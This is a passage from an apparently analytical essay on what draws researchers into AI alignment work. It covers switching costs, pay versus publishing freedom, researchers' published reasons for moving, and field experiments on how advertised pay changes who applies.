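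They then counted how many papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Of the papers that had moved least, 7.4% reached that level, compared with 2.2% of those that had moved furthest. Someone who writes 20 papers could expect one or two to be that highly cited if she stayed close to her old work, and probably none if every paper were a large move.

Such a comparison can mislead if the people who move are different. A scientist might leave a subject because her work there was going badly, and her next papers might then have done poorly anywhere. COVID-19 helps with this, because the pandemic gave researchers of all kinds a reason to move that had nothing to do with how their own work was going. Many moved far. The median score was 0.82 for papers on COVID-19 and 0.60 for other papers, and the penalty remained. (The 0.60 also shows that 0.82 does not mean a break with everything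 a researcher knew, since ordinary papers cite a good many new journals too.)

The pandemic is probably the best available comparison for alignment since 2022. In both cases a problem suddenly seemed urgent, funders offered money quickly, and researchers came from distant fields. Urgency apparently didn't make journals and readers more forgiving of newcomers in 2020, so a roboticist who moves to alignment should expect her early papers to attract less notice than her robotics papers did, even if people are very worried about AI.

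*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee's report on an earlier version of the study, praises the data but says the study explored the benefits of pivoting too little and that fields might have been a better yardstick than journals. It also suggests that the timing of rewards, or changes in what journals prefer, might explain part of the penalty. For someone deciding whether to switch for good, it matters how long the penalty lasts. A long post can carry a researcher through a penalty that falls mainly on the first few papers in a new subject, but a lasting one would continue to affect later papers. Comparing single papers by their distance from past work can't easily show which kind of penalty it is.

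The choice of journals matters even more in machine learning. Nearly all the safety papers that Silva found had appeared at mainstream conferences, so a language-model researcher who moved into red-teaming would keep citing many of the same venues and would score as having hardly moved. That score could be accurate, since she would be using the same methods and writing for the same readers. But it would not show whether she had moved to a question she knew little about.

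### Pay and the freedom to publish

Publications are also part of what a job offers. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, the 2004 study of biologists' job offers described earlier, Scott Stern also modelled how the freedom to do science affects pay. Myers sets out Stern's model in his lecture slides. In simplified form, the salary that an employer and a scientist settle on is

*w* = *γ* if the job does not allow science, and

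*w* = *γ* × (1 + *φβ* − *α*) if it does.

Here *γ* is the scientist's ability in dollars, *α* is her taste for doing science, *β* is what her science earns the employer, and *φ* is the share of that gain which she can bargain for. (This *φ* is unrelated to the one in Myers's equation.)

Suppose *γ* is $200,000, *α* is 0.2, *β* is 0.3 and *φ* is one half. The job that allows science then pays $190,000, so a scientist gives up $10,000 to take it. If her science were worth twice as much to the employer (*β* = 0.6), the same job would pay $220,000. The discount therefore doesn't always apply. Where publications bring a company customers or recruits, scientists who publish may earn more than those who don't.

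Stern compared the job offers each biologist received and found a pay discount. The discount remained when he looked only at offers from outside universities, so it did not simply reflect low academic pay.

The design depends on three assumptions, which Myers lists for his students. First, the offers have to be equally serious, since a half-hearted employer may also offer less money. Stern tried to collect offers from the final round for this reason. Second, employers have to share the same opinion of the candidate. Third, scientists with several offers have to resemble those with only one. If those with several offers are unusually devoted to research, the discount will look larger than it is for everyone else.

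An average can also hide large differences among scientists. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that would or would not let them publish. The extra pay they would need to give up publishing varied widely, and some needed none. Those who cared mostly about advancing knowledge wanted more than those who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more. The pattern is plausible, though nobody in the survey had to turn down a real salary.

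In alignment, then, a promise of open publication should help an employer most with the strongest candidates and with those who care most about the subject. It is less clear what researchers switching from another field would want. Someone new to alignment has no reputation there yet, so publishing matters to her more as a way to build one. In the survey, people with that motive asked for less money to give up publishing, but they had not just left behind their standing in another field. A company that hired a computer vision researcher into a team that publishes nothing would be asking her to lose her old reputation without building a new one, and it might have to pay a lot for that.

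### Does a language-model researcher face the same price?

Some of the costs that Myers has in mind hardly exist in machine learning. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory routinely costs more than $100,000, and a laboratory equipped for one kind of experiment may be of little use for another. Machine learning researchers can use the same computing cluster to train a translation model and to test whether a model deceives its users. They can also reuse their software and most of their skills in running experiments on language models.

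Other costs do carry over. Myers also counts how specialised knowledge affects which ideas a scientist notices and how well she judges them. Someone who has spent ten years on image recognition has to learn which alignment questions are worth asking, and more computing power doesn't help with that. The cost depends on her previous field. A language-model researcher who takes up red-teaming may be making a smaller change than Myers's step from one monkey vaccine to another, but a specialist in robot hardware would be moving much further than in any switch Myers priced.

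Machine learning researchers may also give up more than biologists when they change topics. The leading AI companies pay very well for work that makes models more capable, so a researcher who leaves that work for three years may lose job offers that virologists don't get. Methods also change quickly, so her skills might be out of date when she returns. Grants may matter less to machine learning professors, because they can do some of their work on a modest budget or leave for industry, while biomedical professors often can't keep a laboratory open without grants.

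It is also unclear whether machine learning researchers would need the same $4 million or the same multiple of their usual funding. Biomedical research is expensive, and if what matters to scientists is the increase over their usual funding, the fourfold figure is the one to use. A machine learning group that normally expects $500,000 would then want $2 million for a small change of direction. If language-model researchers find the change only a quarter as hard, which is a guess, $1 million or less might be enough.

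The most serious difficulty is that scientists' beliefs about a topic also affect whether they move to it. Myers's method measures how much money it takes to move scientists a given distance from their current work only if they have no special liking or dislike for the topics on offer, apart from that distance. If they do, he acknowledges, the estimate combines the two effects. This problem may be small for a competition on bacterial infection, but it would be large for alignment, because fear of advanced AI draws many people to the subject. If his study were repeated on alignment calls and researchers came from distant fields for little money, the results wouldn't show whether changing fields takes little money in general or these applicants moved because they were worried about AI. In the earlier choice model, a low *C* and a high *M* reduce reservation pay in the same way.

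### What the price predicts about applicants

Typical alignment grants to university groups are around $500,000, an eighth of Myers's figure. His figure is an expected value, so the comparison also has to account for the odds of winning a grant.

| Chance of winning a $500,000 grant | Expected value | Share of $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $500,000 | 1/8 |
| 1 in 2, as in one of Myers's samples | $250,000 | 1/16 |
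| 1 in 10, roughly as at the AI Safety Fund | $50,000 | 1/80 |
| 1 in 13, as at the Alignment Project | about $38,000 | about 1/100 |

Given the odds of getting funding from the Alignment Project, the money alone would attract a machine learning researcher only if changing her direction by 30% cost about a hundredth of what it costs for a biomedical scientist. Transferable tools probably make the change easier in machine learning, but a hundredfold difference is hard to believe. Yet the project received more than 800 applications.

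Most of those applicants probably already worked on something close to the topic. In Myers's data, closeness to the topic affected who applied more than the size of the fund did. An alignment call should likewise attract many researchers in language models, interpretability and robustness and few in computer vision, and doubling the budget shouldn't change the mix much. The awards described earlier fit this, since most of the named recipients used their existing methods or continued existing work. But funders also prefer applicants with relevant experience, so the list of winners would look much the same even if many people from distant fields had applied and been rejected.

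The ease of applying probably accounts for much of the rest. An NIH application takes weeks to write, while Open Philanthropy's form was 300 words and did not commit applicants to accepting the money. Myers could use applications to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics because applying took so much work. The same inference from a 300-word form would make the amount needed to draw researchers into alignment look far smaller than it is.

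If the switching cost is larger than the award, a researcher is better off relabeling an already planned project as alignment research. Open Philanthropy's reviewers worried about this in 2017. Funders could check for it roughly as Myers did, by scoring how closely recipients' papers from before and after the award match the text of the call, and doing the same for applicants who narrowly missed out. The UK AI Security Institute could begin with the Alignment Project's applications.

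Career stage should also affect who applies, though the evidence is mixed. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* compares the most productive 10% of scientists with everyone else. The productive scientists switch topics less than others for roughly the first 12 years of their careers, and more after that. This is only a correlation, and the early pattern may arise because struggling researchers try one subject after another. Still, it gives funders a reason to doubt that young researchers are always the easiest to move. A doctoral student choosing her first subject has little to lose, but a successful researcher six years into her career may take the most money to attract, because switching would damage the reputation she is still building.

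Job offers avoid some of these problems. A researcher who has one no longer risks being turned down, and the salary is hers to spend. Her employer can also pay for the slow first year, supply colleagues who already know the subject, and put less weight on citations to her first papers. An Anthropic alignment salary of $350,000 for three years comes to about $1 million, a quarter of Myers's price, but a dollar of salary is worth much more to her than a dollar of grant money. His results therefore give more reason to doubt that small grants can bring in researchers from distant subjects than that well-paid jobs can.

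## What do researchers who moved into alignment say moved them?

Several researchers have published their reasons for taking up alignment or related safety work, and they hardly mention pay. They write about problems that interested them, AI systems that surprised them and, in one case, a message that arrived at the right moment. The order of events matters as much as the reasons. A researcher who became worried about AI while talking to a recruiter might have stayed in her old subject if the recruiter had never called, while one who was already worried and looking for work would probably have accepted any reasonable offer.

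### From robots to AI safety

Alex Irpan had worked on robot learning at Google for eight years when he moved to Google DeepMind's safety team in 2024. He wrote on his blog that he had considered changing fields three years earlier, but his team then won a puzzle contest and had to write the next one, which took up his whole 2022. He had also become one of the most senior people in his group and was curious whether he could succeed at something else.

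Irpan preferred reinforcement learning because it can in principle produce systems that outperform people, but robotics had meanwhile moved toward methods that imitate people, which were getting results sooner. He had always cared more about how an agent chooses its actions than about hardware. Language models were beginning to act as agents in software, and he expected software agents to work before general-purpose robots did. Rebuilding expertise takes time, so he thought that if he was going to switch, he should do it early.

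He was also moderately worried about AI. After working through questions such as whether a powerful system would develop goals of its own and whether it would seek power, he put the chance that AI would "wreck everything" at around 2%. He used to think that selling AI products for low-stakes uses would be the best thing for alignment, but watching the market after ChatGPT convinced him that companies were in too much of a hurry to be careful. In the early 2010s safety work had struck him as too theoretical to matter, but much of it now consisted of experiments that suited his skills.

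In the earlier choice model, a 2% risk makes alignment work worth only an extra $4,000 a year to the invented researcher. If her pay stayed the same, she would have to value the new research at another $46,000 a year to cover her $50,000 switching cost. Irpan's account roughly fits this, because he writes at length about what interests him and denies "crunching the numbers". He may also have lost much less than $50,000 by switching, since he kept his employer and expected part of his experience to transfer, and he may care more than she does about a small chance of catastrophe.

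Irpan doesn't mention an outside offer. Google pays about the same for safety work as for other research, so his salary probably changed little. But he needed a team to transfer to, and Google DeepMind had one that was growing fast. If a roboticist with the same boredom and worries had worked at a company without such a team, they would have had to change employers.

### A professor and a message from OpenAI

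In June 2022 Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas, whose later grant for AI safety and complexity theory appears above, announced that he was taking a year's leave to work on alignment at OpenAI. He isn't strictly a machine learning researcher who switched, because he started his doctorate in AI but spent his career on quantum computing. Still, he describes the sequence of events unusually clearly in his post.

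Aaronson writes in *OpenAI!* that he had known since about 2005 of people who warned about AI risk, but had kept his distance because, even if they were right, he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do about it so early. After OpenAI built GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E 2, which makes images, worrying about AGI came to seem to him "more like prudence than like science fiction". When readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment, he treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money wasn't the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer, because he had a terrible record of working on topics out of a sense of duty.

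Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether Aaronson was serious. Aaronson wasn't sure, but after long conversations with Leike and others he concluded that he was. His beliefs about AI had therefore changed before the offer, but he decided only after it. Without Leike's message the exchange might have stayed hypothetical, so a job opening moved someone who was already partly inclined to go, and the size of the salary may have had little to do with it.

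Aaronson's remark about money is better evidence than most because he made it before OpenAI approached him, so he wasn't justifying an offer he had already accepted. But he had a professor's salary, which makes it easier to be indifferent to pay.

The terms made it easier for him to move. He worked mostly from home in Texas, spent 30% of his time running his university's quantum computing centre, and planned to return. When a reader suggested that he was too old to learn AI, he answered that he would be applying the same kind of theory to a new domain.

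Some critics accused Aaronson of waiting until the subject was respectable, and he agreed that he had. He had stayed away until he could point to GPT-3 and similar systems to justify the subject to anyone who criticised him. He thought this was a sensible rule for choosing research topics, though he admitted that "self-serving bias" might be at work. In the earlier model, impressive AI systems can therefore move a researcher in two ways. They can raise her estimate of the danger, *b*, and they can lower her switching cost, *C*, because colleagues no longer think less of her for working on the problem. She may move because of the lower switching cost even if her estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

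Aaronson's one year at OpenAI became two. In *Openness on OpenAI*, written in May 2024, he called his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject a huge mistake. He told a reader that, as a temporary contractor, he held no shares in the company. He planned to turn part of his academic work towards AI safety, recruit students who wanted to work on it, and apply for grants. The $1,650,000 grant in Texas seems to have followed this plan, so it may have let him do more of something he had already chosen. Asked about his reasons, he named misuse of AI, the danger of extinction and scientific curiosity, and said that any of these could justify the work. If he is right, he would have made the same decision without any one of these motives, and also without the salary, as long as he could still pay his bills.

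### New employer, same subject

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) writes that he left because DeepMind's leadership had made it much harder to get security papers approved for publication. He had not changed his mind about AI risk or taken up a new subject. He didn't expect AGI within two or three years, though he was very unsure about that.

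Carlini spent several months deciding whether to join Anthropic, start a security nonprofit or, briefly, apply for a professorship. Several potential funders had shown interest in the nonprofit. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of the most capable models before their release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others. And he could leave the company after two months if the job went badly, whereas he would feel bound to a nonprofit for two or three years to avoid wasting its donors' money. A larger grant wouldn't have changed any of these reasons. Coefficient Giving now looks for founders among researchers at the leading companies, and Carlini's reasoning suggests that some of the best candidates will refuse because they don't want to run an organisation.

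The freedom to publish mattered more to him than to most recruits. Before accepting, he spent well over 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, and became confident that the company would let him publish security research. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. Ordinary applicants can't bargain for such assurances, so they would have to weigh the salary against the existing rules.

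John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher with a background in reinforcement learning, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Aaronson had named him in 2022 among the colleagues he would be working with. When Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in May 2024, Schulman was apparently going to take over OpenAI's main alignment effort, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post from that week. He therefore had a leading role in alignment before he changed employers, partly because of a vacancy at OpenAI, and his move did not add an alignment researcher to the field.

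Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, went into AI safety just after his doctorate rather than switching to it later. He wrote in his farewell letter that he had arrived two years earlier "wanting to contribute to AI safety", as NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* (2026) reports. He already knew what he wanted to do, and a job at a safety-minded company let him do it.

### Turning money down

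Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Free Press Journal reported that he had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that his move surprised some of his friends and family because he had enjoyed his job. He thought there was a real chance that AI could cause serious harm within five years, and he worried about companies using AI models to build more capable ones before anyone knew how to do that safely. At METR he planned to study how models become misaligned during training and whether existing safeguards work.

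Engels gave up the chance to earn shares by moving to a nonprofit, though it isn't public how the salaries compared. His choice is good evidence that he cared about the work more than the extra money. But it is little help in working out how to bring newcomers into alignment. He already worked on DeepMind's AGI safety team, and before that he was a doctoral student in interpretability, according to MATS's short biography, *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, so he lost almost no expertise or reputation by moving.

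Jacob Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, since employees must stay six months to receive any, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. Coxon feared that competition would push companies to skip steps in overseeing their models, although he hadn't seen Anthropic do so. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a rise in the company's valuation.

How much he gave up isn't public. Epoch AI estimates that most researchers at the leading companies receive $1 million in total pay, so he could plausibly have been due $500,000 a year in shares. If so, and if the first six months' worth would have arrived together, he gave up about $250,000 by not working two more months. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Someone with shares from an earlier job can afford to give up pay more easily than a researcher leaving a university, but he could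 also lose money on those shares if his warnings lead governments to slow the industry down.

News coverage favours departures like these. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days. A researcher who quietly leaves a safety team for a better-paid job on another team seldom gives a reason, and nobody reports the move. Bilal Chughtai, who left DeepMind's safety team at about the same time as Engels, also attracted attention with his fears about AI. He said he wanted to help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks. He had entered the field in early 2022, so he too was already in it when the recent warnings appeared.

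| Researcher | Earlier work | Order of events | Did the offer come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, 2022 | Quantum computing and complexity theory | Changed view of AI, then OpenAI's approach, then decision | Before the decision, after the change of view |
| Alex Irpan, 2024 | Robot learning | Wish for a change and worry about AI, then internal transfer | No outside offer described |
| John Schulman, 2024 | Reinforcement learning | Alignment role at OpenAI, then move to Anthropic | No, he was already in alignment |
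| Nicholas Carlini, 2025 | Attacks on machine learning systems | Dispute over publication, then choice between three options | No change of subject |
| Josh Engels, 2026 | Interpretability | Alignment work at DeepMind, then three offers, then METR | No, he was already in alignment |

Only Irpan and Aaronson substantially changed their research subject. Neither had to resign from a secure job to do it, and each could reuse much of what he knew.

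### Researchers who have not moved

These accounts can't show how many people had the same thoughts but didn't move. Interviews and surveys help a little. In February and March 2022, before most of the current openings existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another large conference. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, asked whether the arguments seemed valid, and asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Answers to the question about working on alignment were mixed, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*.

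Of the 55 researchers who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested tended to say they had other priorities or the wrong skills, or would want to see the problem in current systems first.

Agreeing with the argument for AI risk made little difference to whether people said they would work on alignment. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous. Among the 50 people who gave a view on this and also said whether they would work on alignment, 68% of those who accepted the argument said they would not, compared with 69% of those who rejected it. Gates was less likely to ask sceptics about working on alignment, so the sceptics who answered may have been unusually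 open to it, and the true gap could be larger. People who expected AGI sooner were more interested, so expected timing seemed to matter more than agreement.

When Gates later looked for what predicted interest in alignment, fit with researchers' existing work stood out. Researchers wanted to know which alignment problems were close to what they already did, and whether they were free to work on one. Aaronson had asked for the same thing in 2022, and Irpan moved once safety research included work that suited him. This is encouraging for funders, because describing a problem in terms a computer vision researcher recognises costs much less than paying a salary. But almost none of the 97 had an alignment job on offer, so we can't tell from the interviews what they would have done with one.

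Gates's interviews show how poorly people predict their own behaviour. Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. About half reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, roughly a dozen, said the interview had led them to do something new at work. None of the dozen had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

Many researchers also want more safety research without doing any. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in September and October 2019, 17% of those they contacted. They found that 68% wanted AI safety prioritised more than it was at the time. The share was 47% in a similar survey in 2016, but the 2019 survey used a different definition, which covered any work to make AI more robust, more trustworthy or better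 at doing what its operator intends. Such work is easy to support. Only 15% chose the top answer, "very familiar", when asked how well they knew safety, which implied having worked on it. In Silva's later count, safety made up about 3% of conference papers. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but most people who wanted more of this research evidently left it to others. Zhang and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if their own organisation took up military work they opposed, and 31% of the researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over lethal autonomous weapons. But they asked only about familiarity and priority when it came to safety, not whether anyone would take a job in the field or at what pay.

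One of the smaller surveys that touched on money was run in early 2021 by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into the field. It surveyed people interested in AI safety, about half of whom probably came from the audience of the video maker Rob Miles. Academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry and wanted reading lists and project ideas, while people in industry asked more about jobs, internships and fellowships. This surprised the analyst who compared the answers, but it makes sense, since professors can change topic without losing their salaries, unlike engineers who leave a company. The person who ran the survey later recalled that many respondents had asked for help that they didn't know already existed, so some people may only need to hear about an opening.

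Another survey covered 61 people who had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Only two planned to seek funding, but most of the others planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, all of which usually pay, so they may still have needed money.

The best evidence on how AI researchers weigh pay is about jobs in general. For *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed recent AI PhD graduates of leading American universities between November 2019 and January 2020. They received 254 replies, from 11% of those contacted. Between 64% and 70% called each of four things extremely important in a job: room to grow, colleagues and culture, the ability to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical problems. About half said the same of salary, and about half of social impact. Access to computing and data came near the bottom, but an alignment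 researcher today would probably rank it higher, because experiments on the largest models have since become much more expensive.

Respondents could also name up to five considerations that had mattered most when they chose their first job after the doctorate. Among American citizens, 41% named salary and benefits and 42% named social impact. Among international graduates who stayed to work in the United States, 61% named salary and benefits and 44% named immigration. Even a generous grant to work independently may be of little use to someone who needs an employer to sponsor her visa.

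Only about a third of respondents would consider a job at a nonprofit or in government. They rated nonprofit jobs most highly for social impact but found the pay unattractive. Fewer than one in five had ever heard from a recruiter in either sector. The nonprofits and government institutes that have since begun hiring alignment researchers could offer better pay and recruit more actively without changing anyone's view of AI risk.

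### Why the accounts rarely mention pay

People talk about money much more freely when they explain their colleagues' moves than when they explain their own. Fortune (2026) asked three current and two former DeepMind employees why so many researchers had been leaving, and they listed cash-heavy offers from rivals among the causes. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public. Both reports concern AI researchers in general, so alignment researchers may be less interested in money. But people who write farewell posts know that their old and new colleagues will read them, and few would tell either group that they moved for the shares. Someone who joined Google DeepMind's safety team also had to explain her reasons when she applied, so she has already practised an account that leaves out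 pay.

In the Georgetown survey, Aiken and colleagues found that social impact mattered less to graduates when they described a job they had chosen than when they imagined an attractive one. The drop may be partly an artefact of the question formats, since people could rate everything highly in one question but had to pick five items in the other. It is still what one would expect if people value doing good somewhat more in principle than when comparing job offers.

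People may also misremember the order of events. Irpan wrote soon after his transfer, but his claim that he had considered a change three years earlier rests on his own memory. Someone who has just taken a job in alignment has reason to remember old doubts about AI and forget how little they once bothered her. Researchers could check such claims against what people wrote, cited or attended before the offer, as Aaronson's exchange with his readers allows in his case.

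Researchers' accounts of why they moved can be honest and accurate but still mislead without a comparison with people who stayed. Suppose 1,000 researchers think AI is seriously dangerous, and 200 of them work for an employer with an alignment team. Fifteen of the 200 move into alignment, and only five of the other 800 do. All 20 would truthfully say that the danger moved them, but 980 people with the same belief didn't move. Researchers whose employer had a team were 12 times as likely to move (7.5% compared with about 0.6%), though few of the 20 would think to mention the team as a reason. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because people who care about safety may choose employers that have such teams.

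Researchers who publish long explanations of their moves also tend to have job or financial security. Aaronson had a professorship to return to, Irpan thought he had enough of a safety net if he failed, and Carlini called it a huge privilege to leave an excellent job over a disagreement. Postdoctoral researchers have more reason to care about a company salary, and fewer people would read their explanations.

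Asking researchers about their job offers may work better than asking about their motives. Stern compared biologists' job offers, and an economist could do the same for machine learning researchers who have recently received an alignment offer. The data would need to include what each offer paid, what the researcher could have earned elsewhere, and what the researcher had said about AI before the offer. No survey of new alignment researchers or fellowship alumni seems to have collected this. Researchers who turned down the alignment job would be the most useful to include, since they almost never write about it.

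## Does higher pay draw less committed people, and do they leave when the money stops?

Researchers who move into alignment rarely mention pay, so their accounts can't show whether raising it would attract people who care less about making AI safe, which is a common worry. Such people might choose whatever work is easiest to publish, or treat the job as a route to research that makes models more capable. The counterargument is that low pay also keeps out people who do care, since someone who fears advanced AI may still refuse to give up most of a high income. On this view, a better salary mainly gives employers more able applicants to choose from.

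In the earlier choice model, higher pay can attract both more and less committed people. If we ignore switching costs and interest in the research, raising an offer from $150,000 to $200,000 could draw two new applicants. One earns $190,000 and doesn't care about AI risk. The other earns $250,000 and would give up $60,000 to work on it. She is probably the better researcher, if employers pay for ability, and she cares more about AI risk than many who applied at the old salary. The raise lowers applicants' average commitment only if it also attracts enough people like the first, and it does no harm if the employer can tell the two apart.

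### Who applies, and who gets the job

In 2011 the Mexican government tested two salaries while hiring 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents were to identify which public services people lacked and report to the federal government. Recruiters advertised the jobs in 106 localities, each randomly assigned a monthly salary of either 3,750 pesos or 5,000 pesos, then about $500 (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*). A total of 2,254 people took a three-hour exam that tested their reasoning and asked about their personality and attitude to public service.

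The higher salary attracted more able applicants, whose last jobs had paid 22% more and who scored about half a point higher on a 12-question reasoning test. There were also 26% more applicants per locality, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Applicants offered the higher salary also scored slightly higher on an index of motivation for public service, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Dal Bó and colleagues show that, in theory, a higher wage lowers the average applicant's motivation if ability and motivation are unrelated in the population, but raises both ability and motivation if the two rise together strongly enough.

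Job applicants have a reason to sound public-spirited. Dal Bó and colleagues looked for signs that people had slanted their answers to look better and found none, but the answers about behaviour were more mixed. About 60% of applicants at the lower salary reported doing charity work in the past year, compared with roughly 50% at the higher salary. Rates of volunteering were almost the same.

The government then offered jobs to eligible applicants chosen at random. Of those offered the lower salary, 43% accepted, compared with 58% of those offered the higher one. The gap was much wider for jobs over 200 kilometres from home, where about a quarter of the people recruiters reached accepted the low salary and about 80% accepted the high one. The extra 1,250 pesos apparently led many people to accept a move they would otherwise have refused. Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure how well the agents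 worked on the job.

A similar experiment in Zambia tested whether advertising career prospects changes who applies and how well they later work. In 2010 the health ministry was recruiting two community health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. The job was a new civil service post that involved visiting households and referring people to clinics. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied the recruitment poster. In half of the 48 districts, it invited people to "boost your career" and listed the higher posts they might reach, such as nurse. In the other half, it asked whether they wanted to serve their community. Neither poster gave a salary. All the recruits then trained for a year and heard the same things about promotion, so later differences in work between the two groups should come from who had applied.

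The career poster drew applicants with better school exam results, averaging 24.8 points against 23.3 in the other group. They seemed a little less attached to their communities (2.34 against 2.51 on the researchers' scale), although this gap could also be chance. The gap disappeared among the people hired, who scored 2.55 in both groups, because the hiring panels chose largely on exam results and the strongest candidates in each group were equally attached. Ashraf and colleagues calculate that if the panels had picked at random, the career districts would typically have hired slightly less attached people.

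Their explanation is that able people have more to give up. Someone with excellent results could earn more elsewhere, so if she applies to be a village health assistant, she must care about the work. The researcher on $250,000 in the example above is in the same position.

Over the next 18 months, assistants from the career districts averaged 94 more household visits than the others, who made 319 each, and organised about twice as many community meetings. Differences in the traits the researchers had measured explained less than half of the gap in visits. Women in the career districts gave birth at health centres 30% more often, and about 16% of young children there were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere. The underweight figures are less certain because they come from a survey of a few hundred households.

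The ambitious recruits didn't leave sooner either. In both groups, about 18% had stopped reporting visits after the compulsory first year. By 2019, only five of the original 307 assistants had applied for training for a higher post.

### When better pay makes a job look different

In Uganda, advertising more money did harm. The development charity BRAC was recruiting village women as part-time health promoters, who visit households, check on pregnant women and sell goods such as soap and salt. They receive no salary but keep a profit on what they sell, so their earnings vary widely. For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied which true figure for monthly earnings appeared on the recruitment leaflets. Leaflets in some villages gave the highest, 200,000 shillings (about $59), while others gave the average (about $9) or the lowest (about $2).

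About three women applied for each vacancy when the leaflet advertised the highest earnings, and about two when it advertised the lowest, according to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run field trials on poverty. But the extra applicants partly replaced more committed ones. An earlier version of the study, in Deserranno's *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), reports that women who had volunteered in health before were 36% less likely to apply if they saw the highest figure, while women who had not were three times as likely to apply.

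The women whom BRAC hired differed in the same way. Deserranno asked them to donate privately to a public health charity, which is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. Those recruited with the highest pay figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest.

She also showed the leaflets to a separate group of women and asked about the job without inviting them to apply. Of those who saw the highest pay figure, 47% thought health promoters do the work mainly to earn money, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest. The women had never dealt with BRAC or met a health promoter, so they judged the job's usefulness to the village partly by what it seemed to pay.

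Over two years, roughly a third of the promoters recruited with the highest earnings figure quit, compared with about a fifth of those recruited with the lowest. Those recruited with the highest figure had expected more than they got and also cared less about the work. Deserranno tried to separate these effects by comparing women who were equally generous and public-spirited. The gap in quitting then shrank by 40%, and what remained could have been chance, so weaker commitment probably accounts for a good part of the gap and disappointment for some of the rest. Promoters recruited with the lowest figure also carried out more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC has since begun to stress in its recruitment that the job is voluntary and to play down the earnings.

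| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recruiters varied | Salary of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos | Poster about a career or about the community | Highest, average or lowest earnings |
| Applicants | Abler, at least as motivated on the main index | Abler, perhaps less attached to the community | More of them, but fewer past volunteers |
| People hired | More of those chosen accepted | Abler, equally attached | Less generous |
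| In the job | No measurement | 29% more visits, equal retention | More quitting, fewer checks |

Differences in what applicants already knew about the job probably explain some of the disagreement. Deserranno argues that when a job is familiar, higher pay attracts people who value money without putting off those who want to help. In Mexico, the two salaries offered were ordinary government pay and differed by a third. In Uganda, the job was new and involved selling soap, and the pay advertised on the leaflets differed almost thirtyfold. Zambia's job was also new, but its career poster pointed towards nursing, which most people would see as further service to the sick.

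Some employers also had more candidates to choose from. Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each post and could pick the strongest, while BRAC had two or three candidates in a village. Deserranno suggests that the women in her study differed little in education and income, so there were few abler people for a higher figure to attract. Even with a more varied pool, raising the offer may do little. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues on agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone, reports that financial incentives mattered and did little to crowd out other motives, but that there was "no good news" on recruitment.

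### From village health posts to alignment research

Alignment employers have more applicants to choose from than the Zambian panels did. MATS has at least 14 applicants for every place, and the UK's Alignment Project had about 13 for every award. If the most able applicants are also committed, these employers could pay more without ending up with less committed people.

Accepting a job is evidence of commitment only if it pays less than the strongest applicants could earn elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute and most nonprofits pay less, so someone who leaves a company for either has shown that she values the work. Joining a company's own alignment team is weaker evidence. A safety job at Google DeepMind, for example, pays about as much as the company's other research jobs, so accepting one reveals little about an engineer's commitment. That may be partly why the company asks applicants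 to explain their motives.

It is also harder to notice when an alignment researcher has stopped caring. A ministry can count household visits, and households can confirm them. But a researcher who has lost interest in alignment can publish respectable papers for years that make language models slightly more reliable and have little to do with controlling dangerous ones. Employers would need alignment experts to see the difference, and they are scarce.

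Ambitious recruits can also leave alignment more easily than Zambian health assistants could leave their posts. A health assistant had to wait two years before applying for a higher post, and then needed the ministry's support and a place at a training school. An alignment researcher at an AI company might need only a few conversations to move to a team that improves the company's products. The career poster worked partly because the promotions it advertised took a long time and led to other health care jobs.

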